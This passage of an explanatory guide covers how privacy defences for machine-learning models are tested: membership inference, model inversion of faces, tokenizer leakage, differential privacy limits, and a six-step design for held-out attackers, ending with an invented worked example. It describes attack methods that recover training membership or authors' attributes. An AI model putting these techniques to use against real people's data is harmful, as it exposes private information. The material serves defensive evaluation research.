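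The attack works because models usually fit their training records better than new ones. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (Song and Mittal, 2020) tested a model that predicts a hospital patient's main procedure from the rest of the discharge record. The model was correct on 99.95% of its training records and 51.8% of others. An attacker who already has a patient's record can query the model and guess that the record was in the training data whenever the prediction is correct. This guess is right for 99.95% of members (records in the training data) and for the 48.2% of non-members that the model gets wrong. With equal numbers of each, the attacker is right (99.95 + 48.2)/2, or 74%, of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

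Most researchers used more elaborate attackers that read the model's confidence in every possible answer. The attacker trains *shadow models* on similar data to imitate the target model. It knows which records each shadow model learned from, so it can use the shadow models' outputs to train a classifier that separates members from non-members.

### Two defences with an attacker in the loop

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization*, put such a classifier inside the model's own training. An attack network receives a record, its true label and the model's confidence scores, and estimates the probability that the record is a member. The model then trains to minimise

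prediction error + λ × (the attack network's success),

where λ sets the weight on privacy. Training alternates between several updates of the attack network and one update of the model. On shopping records called Purchase100, this lowered attack accuracy from 67.6% to 51.6%. On the Texas hospital records, it fell from 63.0% to 51.0%. The models' accuracy on new records fell by about 4 points.

Nasr and colleagues claimed that no adversary could design a better attack than the one they trained their defence against. Their proof uses the convergence result for generative adversarial networks, so it assumes that the attack network has enough capacity and reaches its optimum.

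Their results show that the real network fell short of this. The defended Purchase100 model was right about 92.2% of its training records and 76.5% of new ones, so an attacker who guessed "member" whenever the model was right would have been correct about 58% of the time. For one defended image classifier, the same calculation gives 61%, but they reported 50.7% for their attack network. Their measure may explain part of the gap, because they averaged the probability that the attack network gave to the right answer. A network that was usually right but unsure would score close to 50%.

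MemGuard (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) leaves the trained model alone and adds noise to its confidence scores. The defender trains an attack classifier and looks for the smallest noise that makes this classifier give a membership probability of 0.5. Jia and colleagues considered making the classifier wrong instead, but an attacker who knew about the defence could reverse its answers. The noise never changes the model's top answer, because even a 1% change might be intolerable in finance or health care.

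The MemGuard paper tested its defence against attackers other than the defender's own classifier, including neural networks of different designs, a random forest, and two attackers adapted to the defence. With enough noise, the accuracy of all of them fell to about chance.

### What simple rules recovered

Song and Mittal attacked both defences with rules that need no neural network. One rule labels an example a member if the model classifies it correctly. Others do so if the model's confidence in the correct class is above a threshold, or if its scores show little uncertainty. They used shadow models to set a separate threshold for each class.

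| Defence | Data | Designers' attackers, no defence | Designers' attackers, with defence | Best simple rule, no defence | Best simple rule, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial regularisation | Purchase100 | 67.6% | 51.6% | 67.1% | 59.5% |
| Adversarial regularisation | Texas hospitals | 63.0% | 51.0% | 67.8% | 58.6% |
| MemGuard | Location check-ins | 81.1% | 50.1% | 78.1% | 69.1% |
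| MemGuard | Texas hospitals | 74.0% | 50.3% | 79.4% | 74.2% |

Adversarial regularisation removed about half of the attackers' advantage over guessing, compared with about 90% according to its designers' figures. Song and Mittal got about the same protection from *early stopping*, which means ending ordinary training sooner and avoids the complication of an attack network. With the model similarly accurate on new records, early stopping held the best attack to 59.2% accuracy on Purchase100 and 59.5% on the hospital records.

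MemGuard did worst on the hospital records, where the most successful rule was to check whether the top answer was correct. MemGuard can't stop this attack because it never changes the top answer. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) makes the same point about other defences that only mask confidence scores, such as rounding the scores or showing only the highest few.

The reason Jia and colleagues' attackers missed this clue is less obvious. Song and Mittal say that even the adapted attackers were built without knowledge of MemGuard's exact noise algorithm. That seems too strong, because one of them was trained on noisy examples generated with MemGuard's own search. But it was based on an attacker that received the scores sorted by size, with no record of which answer each score belonged to, so it couldn't check whether the top answer was correct. Another attacker, the network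 from Nasr and colleagues, received the true label as well as the scores, so it had the information needed to apply the simple rule but didn't learn to in training.

### The records most at risk

Researchers often measure membership attacks by their true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. This is the share of members an attacker identifies when it wrongly labels at most one non-member in a thousand as a member. Random guessing would identify 0.1% of members.

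Suppose an attacker identifies 2.1% of members at this threshold, in a test with 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. It labels 210 members and 10 non-members as members, so about 95% of those labels are right. If it labels the rest as non-members, its overall accuracy is only 51%.

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr used this measure to re-test five defences in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024). They also focused on the most vulnerable records, which they imitated with test records called *canaries*. A mislabelled photograph is a typical canary, because a model can usually reproduce the wrong label only by memorising that photograph. The researchers chose suitable canaries for each defence, but designed new attacks for only two, HAMP and self-supervised learning.

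| Defence | How it works | Standard test | Most vulnerable records | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | Trains the model to be less confident and alters its scores | 2.1% | 28.5% | 14 times |
| RelaxLoss | Keeps the error on training records from getting too low | 2.2% | 74.1% | 34 times |
| SELENA | Learns each record's answer from models that never saw that record | 6.8% | 52.7% | 8 times |
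| Self-supervised learning (SimCLR) | Learns image features without labels, then adds a classifier | 5.8% | 40.6% | 7 times |
| Self-supervised learning (MoCo) | Same idea, with a different training method | 2.0% | 65.0% | 33 times |
| Data-free distillation | Trains a second model on synthetic images | 1.3% | 72.2% | 56 times |
| DP-SGD, first setting | Limits each record's influence and adds noise | 2.2% | 9.5% | 4 times |
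| DP-SGD, second setting | Same, with different settings | 0.7% | 2.7% | 4 times |
| None | | 13.4% | 100% | 7 times |

Better attacks explain only part of these increases. The undefended model's figure also rose sevenfold, to the maximum of 100%, so much of the change must come from looking at vulnerable records instead of average ones. The fourth column gives a fairer comparison. All five defences protected the vulnerable records to some extent, but none protected them nearly as well as DP-SGD.

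Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) conclude in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* that these attacks are weak threats under realistic conditions, and that relying on them to test privacy can lead designers to give up too much accuracy. Tests usually use equal numbers of members and non-members, which can make an attack look more dangerous than it would be in practice. If only 100 of 100,000 candidates were members, the attacker in the earlier example would correctly name about 2 members and wrongly name about 100 non-members. But this doesn't make a defence's low score reassuring, because the same attacker could be far more successful against a vulnerable record, or might already have narrowed down the candidates.

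### What differential privacy guarantees

DP-SGD is a training method based on differential privacy. A method is *differentially private* if adding or removing any one record changes the probability of every possible outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a tiny allowance δ. For membership inference, this means

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, no attacker can identify more than 0.27% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. This limit, which no attack test can establish, holds for every record, however unusual, and for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

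The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. When ε is above about 6.9, the inequality no longer rules out identifying every member at that false-positive rate. Aerni and colleagues tuned DP-SGD for accuracy and used so little noise that its formal guarantee was meaningless. DP-SGD's good result in the table is therefore a test result like the others, and a stronger attack could overturn it.

Even a strong guarantee has limits. If it covers single records, it can be up to ten times weaker, measured by ε, for a person who contributed ten. It also doesn't stop a model from learning general facts. A differentially private model could learn that RS means Swiss army training and use that to infer the sex of the student in the earlier example, whether or not the student's comment was in its training data. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025),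 published by the US standards agency NIST, helps organisations judge privacy promises. It gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes re-identification impossible.

### Removing the clue from a tokenizer

*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, a study from October 2026, looks in a tokenizer for signs that a text was in the training data. Common tokenizers give a string its own token only if it appears often enough in their training text. Suppose an orchid growers' forum constantly uses the word "pseudobulb", which is rare elsewhere. If a tokenizer has a token for that word, the forum was probably in the training text.

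On websites from a large web collection, an attack based on such rare tokens had an AUC of 0.822 before the defence removed the telling tokens and 0.548 afterwards. An attacker that knew about the removal and reweighted the same kinds of clue reached 0.653. The attacker that reached 0.694 measured how efficiently the tokenizer now split each site's text. On the orchid forum, "pseudobulb" would now take several tokens instead of one, so the removal itself would leave a trace.

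*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* reports similar results for other defences. Dropping tokens that appeared fewer than 64 times held a fixed attacker to an AUC of 0.609, but an adapted one reached 0.761. A much higher cut-off brought the adapted attacker down to about 0.591, but removed roughly 115,000 of the 200,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Limiting each site's contribution seemed to work with a vocabulary of 12,000 tokens, where the AUC was 0.523, but the AUC rose to 0.725 with 200,000 tokens.

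The undefended results may understate the leak. With a vocabulary of 80,000, the main attack's AUC rose from 0.750 without a defence to 0.822 after the tokenizer dropped tokens that appeared fewer than 64 times. This is probably because the researchers re-tuned the attack for defended tokenizers but used fixed weights for undefended ones. To measure how much a defence helps, they would need to tune the attack equally well on both.

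### Reconstructing faces

Smith and colleagues, also writing in October 2026, studied *model inversion*, in which an attacker uses a face classifier to reconstruct what people in its training data look like. The attacker has full access to the classifier. An image generator produces a face, and the attacker repeatedly adjusts the generator's input to raise the classifier's score for the target person. A separate classifier then checks whether the final image matches the target.

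Defence papers often run this attack with its published settings. Smith and colleagues replaced the attack's loss function, the quantity it minimises, and made its initial adjustments ten times larger. The table shows the share of reconstructions that the usual grader matched to the right person on one set of celebrity photographs.

| Model | Standard attack | Strongest attack tested |
|---|---|---|
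| No defence | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |

NegLS works partly by suppressing the gradients, the signals the attacker uses to adjust the image. The standard attack failed when those signals became weak, even though much of the information was still there. NegLS still gave some protection, and on a second set of photographs the new attacks raised its result only from 34.0% to 35.9%.

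The measured success rate also depends on which classifier grades the images. Smith and colleagues scored the same saved images with a second classifier, trained to resist small, deliberate distortions. The success rate rose from 43.0% to 90.1% for one target model trained in a similar way, but fell from 82.3% to 46.3% for the undefended model. The second grader is therefore not simply better at finding leaks. The two graders rely on different features of a face, and Smith and colleagues treat neither as ground truth.

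They compare the failed attacks with an earlier problem in research on *adversarial examples*, which are inputs changed slightly to make a classifier answer wrongly. Attackers often find these changes by following gradients. Some defences made the gradients useless without removing the classifier's weakness, so standard attacks failed and the defences looked strong. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that seven of the nine defences they examined from one conference relied on this effect, and they developed ways around it.

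### Different causes, different remedies

Only adversarial regularisation and MemGuard were tuned directly on an attacker's outputs. Testing them requires an attacker that was not used in the tuning, and MemGuard shows that using a different type of classifier may not be enough. The new attacker also has to use information that the defence does not change, such as whether the model's top prediction is correct.

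Neither the five defences that Aerni and colleagues tested nor the tokenizer defences train against an attack classifier. Their low scores came mainly from weak attacks or from averages that hid the vulnerable records. Stronger attacks and better-chosen test records can correct those scores without changing the defences.

The image defences were tuned to the standard attack only indirectly. NegLS did not use that attack in training, but when a whole field tests defences with one attack at fixed settings, researchers tend to keep the designs that beat it. Smith and colleagues argue that the field's defences have become overfitted to this test. A stronger attack fixes the problem only until researchers start using it as the standard for choosing defences.

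A stronger attack should first be shown to work on an undefended model. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) does this when testing a defence against membership inference. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an attacker adapted to the defence identified 24% of vulnerable members in undefended models, compared with 17% for a standard attacker. Against the defence, the adapted attacker did about as well as guessing. Another attack failed against the defence too, but this is little evidence of protection because its AUC was only 0.53 on undefended models.

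## How should a test with held-out attackers be set up?

Ren, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *How do we measure privacy in text?*, surveyed 47 papers that measured privacy. Many of these papers tested whether an attacker could trace an anonymised text back to its original or to a person, but most of those tests used a single fixed attacker and rarely varied the information it had. A more reliable test has six steps.

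1. State what the attacker knows and what it is trying to find out.
2. Divide the people in the data into three groups, for building the defence, training attackers and final testing.
3. Choose the held-out attackers and fix their budgets.
4. Freeze the defence.
5. Run each attacker once on the final group.
6. Report the strongest attacker's score, with an interval.

### What the attacker knows

The survey found six meanings of privacy. Eighteen of the papers checked whether names and other identifiers were gone, while nine tested whether an attacker could infer a personal attribute. A tool can do well on the first measure and badly on the second, so Ren and colleagues recommend choosing a measure that matches the claim.

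The description of the attacker should be specific enough for someone else to repeat the attack. Li and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker that has other posts by every student in the data and ranks all the students as possible authors. They divide the attacker's score by the score expected from a random ranking, which makes collections with different numbers of students easier to compare. The description should also include whether the attacker has the defence's software, how many labelled examples it has, and whether it sees one text per person or many.

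European data protection law offers a rough standard, which is whether someone could identify a person by means "reasonably likely to be used". British guidance recommends a "motivated intruder" test, in which a person tries to identify people in the data using web searches or knowledge of the field. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that this guidance now requires evaluators to consider language models too.

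If a designer claims that a rewriter makes people anonymous in general, the test should also include attributes that played no part in development. Krčo and colleagues tested the kind of rewriter that uses feedback from an attacker. It greatly reduced the risk of identification when they specified exactly which attributes to hide, but did worse when the list was generic or inaccurate.

### Dividing the people

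Evaluators should divide the data by person because an attacker can learn to recognise individuals. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* gives the simple example of a program that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients walk at 0.6 and 0.2. If the program is trained on some of each person's recordings and tested on the rest, it scores 100%, because each speed belongs to one person. If it is tested on people who were not in the training data, it scores about 50%, because the slow healthy person looks like a patient and the fast patient looks healthy. *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram* reports similarly inflated scores in a large medical study.

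In a privacy test, this mistake makes a defence look worse than it is. An attacker that recognises Anna's writing from its training data, where she was labelled a woman, hasn't necessarily learned anything that works on strangers. *A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution* (2026) splits texts at random for attackers that infer an author's identity or gender. That suits the identity test, where the attacker needs samples of each candidate's writing. But in the gender test, an author with several texts could have some on each side of the split.

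In a test of authorship or voice, the evaluator can still assign each person to only one of the three groups. Within the final group, some of each person's texts or recordings serve as known samples, and the attacker tries to match the others to them.

Attackers need a training group separate from the rewriter's because the rewriter may hide an attribute unusually well in the texts it was trained on. An attacker trained on those rewrites would then learn from texts that reveal less of the attribute than those in the final test.

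### Fixing the budgets

An attacker's budget includes its labelled examples, computing time, queries to the defence and the number of settings it may try. The attacker can use part of its training group to choose settings, but not the final group. Fixing the budget in advance stops an evaluator from giving up on an attack as soon as the defence looks good. If an attacker's training breaks down, the result is missing and doesn't count as a pass for the defence.

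Duong and colleagues wrote down their main analyses and predictions in dated files before running them, and reported the predictions that failed. But their main attacker, GPT-4o-mini, also supplied the "true" labels for the medical texts. A new test should take its labels from another source. GPT-4o-mini also runs on a company's servers, and its answers drifted between sessions, so a new test should use a saved copy of each model where possible.

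Freezing the defence means saving its weights, instructions and random settings. If the designer changes any of them after seeing a result, the test has to start again with a new attacker.

### Five levels of attacker

Each attacker in the table has more information or freedom than the one before it. The last column gives the strongest claim a designer can make if that attacker performs close to chance.

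| Attacker | What it can use | What a pass allows the designer to claim |
|---|---|---|
| In-loop | Whatever it used during development | Tuning worked against this attacker |
| Unseen model family | The protected text | Protection carries over to this model without retraining |
| Retrained on protected outputs | Protected texts with true labels | This kind of model couldn't learn the attribute from this many examples |
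| Rule-aware | A description of the changes | Knowing the rule didn't help this attacker undo them |
| Fully adapted | The defence, labelled outputs, the rule, and freedom to design a new attack | This team couldn't recover the attribute within its budget |

Even passing the last level doesn't establish that the attribute is gone. *Excess Separability* (2026) likewise argues that a negative result from a probe is only weak evidence that the information is absent.

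A failure at any level shows that the defence leaks, provided the controls described below rule out a faulty test. For example, *ECHO* (2026) describes an attack that links anonymous peer reviews to submitted papers. The attacker's top ten guesses included the right match 63.4% of the time before rewriting and 49.7% after a language model had heavily paraphrased the reviews, compared with 5.3% by chance. The reviews still leaked even though the attacker had not adapted to the paraphrasing, and a retrained attacker might have found more.

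Testing a defence only against an unseen model can make it look too strong. In *I Am No One* (2026), a rewriter lowered an authorship classifier's F1 (a score out of 100 that combines two kinds of error) from 77 to about 21. A classifier retrained on rewritten text scored 35. The rewriter still gave considerable protection, but less than the first test suggested.

Giving an attacker more information doesn't guarantee a higher score. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse on some edited medical texts after Duong and colleagues told it the editing rules. A better attacker would have ignored information that didn't help, so the evaluator should run the attack at every level of information and report the highest score. For AUC, this means the score farthest from 0.5. The fully adapted attacker should also look for the most vulnerable people, since an average score can hide them.

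### When a held-out attacker stops being held out

Suppose a held-out attacker identifies the sex of 65% of authors from their rewritten comments. The designer studies its correct guesses, changes the rewriter and runs the attacker again, and its accuracy falls to 56%. Because its answers guided the revision, the attacker is now an in-loop attacker, and the 56% is an in-loop score.

Repeated testing can also fit a system to the test data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this with 10,000 training records and 10,000 test records. Each record contained 10,000 random numbers and a random yes-or-no label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst looked for numbers that were correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from 500 of them. It scored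 over 63% on the test records because the analyst had used those records to choose the numbers.

Dwork and colleagues also developed Thresholdout, a program that checks an analyst's results against the test data without showing the analyst the data. If a result from the training data holds up on the test data, the program only confirms this. Otherwise, it gives an answer with noise added. The analyst therefore learns very little about particular test records and can safely reuse the test data many times.

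How much harm reuse does in practice is less clear. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) points to Kaggle competitions, where a final test on unused data often shows that entrants have overfitted to the reused test set. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues that test sets often stay reliable for longer than the worst-case theory predicts, because the models people try tend to be similar. Successive versions of a rewriter may also be similar to one another.

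After a rewriter has been revised to beat one attacker, the evaluator needs a new attacker as well as new comments. The revised rewriter will probably beat the old attacker on new comments too, so protecting the test data doesn't make that attacker independent again. The simplest precaution is to keep one attacker in reserve, preferably with a separate team.

### Why two models from one family are a weak separation

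Models from one company often share training data and design, so they may miss the same clues. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025). Across 349 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and about 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture. On another leaderboard, two closely related Llama models gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong.

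Choosing a model from another company helps, but the two models may still have a lot in common. On the second leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found confident mistakes that GPT and Claude models shared, though only in a small exploratory test.

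These studies used exam-style questions, so the figures may differ for guesses about personal attributes. Still, an evaluator shouldn't treat three language models as three independent tests. If each model misses a kind of clue 30% of the time, all three will miss it about 3% of the time when their errors are independent, but 30% of the time when they always fail together. At least one held-out attacker should work differently, for example by counting short sequences of characters.

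### Controls that catch a misleading attacker

An attacker may fail because it is badly built, or succeed for reasons unrelated to the defence. Five controls help detect these problems.

The evaluator asks the attacker for a guess without showing it a document. *The Conundrum of Trustworthy Research on Attacking Personally Identifiable Information Removal Techniques* (Ochs and Habernal, 2026) explains why this is necessary. When a language model had no useful clue to a masked Czech name, it guessed common names such as Jan Novák. If a real Jan Novák had been in the data, the attack would have counted as a success even though the text revealed nothing.

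**Unprotected text.** The evaluator also runs the same attacker on the original texts. When Loiseau and colleagues did this for five anonymisation tasks, the originals scored 0 out of 100 for privacy on three tasks and about 6 on the other two, so their measures could detect private information when it was there. If an attacker scores 52% on the originals and 51% on the rewrites, the evaluator learns almost nothing about the defence from the second score.

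**Shuffled labels** can show whether the same people appear in both the training and final groups. The evaluator gives each person one random label for all of their texts and trains the attacker again. If everyone in the final group is new, the result should be close to chance. A result consistently above chance suggests that the groups overlap. In the walking-speed example, mixing each person's recordings between training and testing would still give 100%, because the program would have learned each person's label in training.

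This control comes from research on probes. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) compares a probe's accuracy on a real property of language with its accuracy on random labels, which it can learn only by memorising them. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) warn that the two accuracies can be similar, which makes a high score on the real property hard to interpret.

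The final group should contain nobody from the other two groups. If the designer claims that the protection works on other websites, the evaluator should also train new attackers on those sites, which Barrett and colleagues did not do.

A retrained attacker should be tested after training on several amounts of data, such as 75, 150, 300 and 600 people. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) treats performance at one training size as a single point on a curve. Suppose attackers trained on 100 people score 60% against defence A and 52% against defence B, but attackers trained on 10,000 people score 62% and 75%. Defence B is better only against attackers with little data. If the attacker's score is still rising at the largest training size, the designer should limit the claim to attackers with no more data than that.

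### Attackers that already know the answer

Ochs and Habernal argue that many attacks on anonymised documents have looked more successful than they were. In one study they criticise, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2024) gave GPT-4 news reports about seven Swiss court cases, and it named the people in five of the cases. The names were already in the news reports, so even perfect masking of the court documents couldn't have kept them secret. In another, GPT-3 recognised 59% of celebrities from masked biographies, but it had been trained on Wikipedia and other pages about them.

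Lukas and colleagues (2023) tested memory more directly. They trained GPT-2 models on original documents and then had them fill in the masked names. The models recovered up to 18% of the names in one collection of court cases, but none when they were trained on masked documents instead.

Ochs and Habernal tried to avoid this problem by using documents that their attacking model, gpt-oss-120b, was unlikely to have seen. They collected 28 Czech court notices, which courts normally unlink within 30 days, and transcripts of 41 travel videos with fewer than 100 views. The videos appeared after the model's release. The model had three guesses for each masked item and recovered the exact text of 5.5% of items in the notices and 19.1% in the transcripts.

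Some of these were real failures by the masking software. In one court notice, it masked two mentions of a person's name and missed a third. In one video transcript, an unmasked reference to an "I Love NY" gift shop gave away the location. But the figure for the videos was also inflated, because most of the names the model recovered belonged to public or religious figures such as Buddha. It never recovered the names the video makers gave when introducing themselves.

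Contamination usually makes a defence look worse, so checking for it matters most when a held-out attacker succeeds. The model may match a rewritten post to an author whose sex it learned from other text during pretraining, even if the rewrite contains no clue. Testing the same model on the original text doesn't remove this problem. A small classifier trained from scratch has had no pretraining, so its result is a useful comparison.

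Synthetic comments don't fully avoid contamination either. Yukhymenko and colleagues published theirs in 2024, so newer models may have seen both the comments and the answers. Ochs and Habernal add that an attacker may share the stereotypes of the model that wrote the comments, which would make the attack too easy. The comments may also lack real connections between people's lives and their writing, which would make the attack too hard.

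Ochs and Habernal conclude that researchers need truly private data to settle how well these attacks work, and that public researchers can't currently run such a test openly. Their university's ethics board refused to let them use leaked documents. Their conclusion may be too pessimistic for attribute inference, because researchers could ask volunteers to write new comments and agree to the test, although the samples would probably be smaller and less natural.

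### How much do the evaluator's choices matter?

Duong and colleagues audited this by keeping the edited texts fixed and changing one part of the evaluation at a time. For each pair of edited versions, they recorded which was more private, or no clear difference if the 99% interval included zero.

Changing the attacker's model family changed 124 of 504 verdicts, or about 25%. Only five of those reversed. In the other 119, a clear difference became unclear or an unclear one became clear. By comparison, recalculating the intervals with new random seeds changed only 1% to 4% of verdicts.

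A reader can therefore put some trust in a large difference between two defences, but much less in a small one. On the court judgments, neutral rewriting leaked 0.022 and 0.042 less than redaction under two model families, but 0.023 more under Llama. All three differences were statistically clear. The audit may understate how much the choice of attacker matters, because all three families were language models that had not been retrained on the edited texts.

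Some questions led the attacker to the wrong person because the phrase meant to identify someone also matched another person. This ambiguity affected 73 of the 244 questions about someone's sex in the court judgments. An evaluator who doesn't check for it can mistake the attacker's confusion about who is meant for privacy, as the AUC results for these judgments showed.

Scoring choices also changed some conclusions. One attacker sometimes refused to answer, and whether one editor was clearly more private than another on the medical texts depended on how those refusals were scored. A language-model rewriter leaked less than Duong and colleagues' own editor when they averaged the results for sex and occupation, but more on sex alone.

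### What to report

Duong and colleagues turned these problems into a reporting checklist.

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Score | Leakage, movement towards wrong answers as well as right ones, and AUC where it applies; an explanation if they disagree; a rule-aware attack if the rule is public |
| People | The same way of identifying each person for every defence; separate results for the first person named and for others |
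| Attacker | Every attacker used, including any that reverses a result; whether it knew the rule; results under both treatments of refusals |
| Uncertainty and meaning | Reversals separately from differences that became unclear; the smallest difference the test could detect; evidence that the utility measure works |

The last item is easy to overlook. Duong and colleagues used three language models to judge how much content an edit preserved, and two of them failed a basic check on text that nobody had edited further.

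The checklist doesn't require a retrained attacker or a split by person, so a report should add both. Ren and colleagues recommend testing different kinds of anonymiser in the same way, since researchers often use one measure for redaction and another for synthetic text. They also recommend more tests with human intruders, who may notice clues that automatic attackers miss.

### A worked evaluation

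All the figures in this example are invented. A designer is building a rewriter to hide authors' sex in forum comments. The data contain one comment from each of 1,600 people, half of them men. The designer uses 600 of the comments to build the rewriter, gives another 600 to the attackers for training and keeps the remaining 400 for the final test. All the comments are newer than the language models in the test.

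Before testing, the designer decides that the rewriter passes against an attacker only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the attacker's AUC lies between 0.40 and 0.60. The lower limit matters because an AUC far below 0.50 also shows a leak, which an attacker could use by reversing the ranking. With 200 men and 200 women, an interval centred on 0.50 extends about 0.06 either way, so the test is large enough for a good defence to pass.

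The unseen model comes from a different company than the in-loop attacker. The retrained attacker is a classifier that learns from rewritten comments by the 600 people in its training group. The rule-aware attacker is the unseen model given a description of the rewriter. A separate team has three weeks to build the fully adapted attacker, using a copy of the rewriter and comments from the same 600 people.

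| Attacker | AUC, original comments | Accuracy, rewritten comments (95% interval) | AUC, rewritten comments (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-loop | 0.91 | 51% (46% to 56%) | 0.52 (0.46 to 0.58) |
| Unseen model family | 0.90 | 55% (50% to 60%) | 0.58 (0.52 to 0.64) |
| Retrained | 0.88 | 63% (58% to 68%) | 0.68 (0.63 to 0.73) |
| Rule-aware | 0.90 | 57% (52% to 62%) | 0.60 (0.54 to 0.66) |
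| Fully adapted | 0.92 | 66% (61% to 71%) | 0.72 (0.67 to 0.77) |

The attackers that need training were trained on original comments for the second column and on rewritten comments for the last two. When given no text, the language models were right 50% of the time. With shuffled labels, the retrained attacker's AUC averaged 0.50. All the attackers did well on the original comments, so their low scores on the rewrites aren't due to an inability to do the task.

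The rewriter passes only against the in-loop attacker. The fully adapted attacker keeps about half of its advantage, with an AUC 0.22 above chance, compared with 0.42 on the original comments. A designer who tested only with the in-loop attacker would naturally have concluded that the comments no longer reveal the author's sex.

Choosing the highest of four held-out scores slightly exaggerates the leak. When the intervals are widened to allow for all four attackers, the strongest attacker's interval is 0.66 to 0.78, still well above chance. More training data would probably help the attackers, since the retrained attacker's AUC rose from 0.56 with 75 people to 0.60 with 150, 0.64 with 300 and 0.68 with 600, with no sign of levelling off.

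The designer may then write:

> "The rewriter made the author's sex harder to infer from single comments by 400 new people, but did not hide it. The strongest attacker had access to a copy of the rewriter and to labelled comments by 600 other people. Its AUC was 0.72 on the rewritten comments (95% interval 0.67 to 0.77), compared with 0.92 on the originals."
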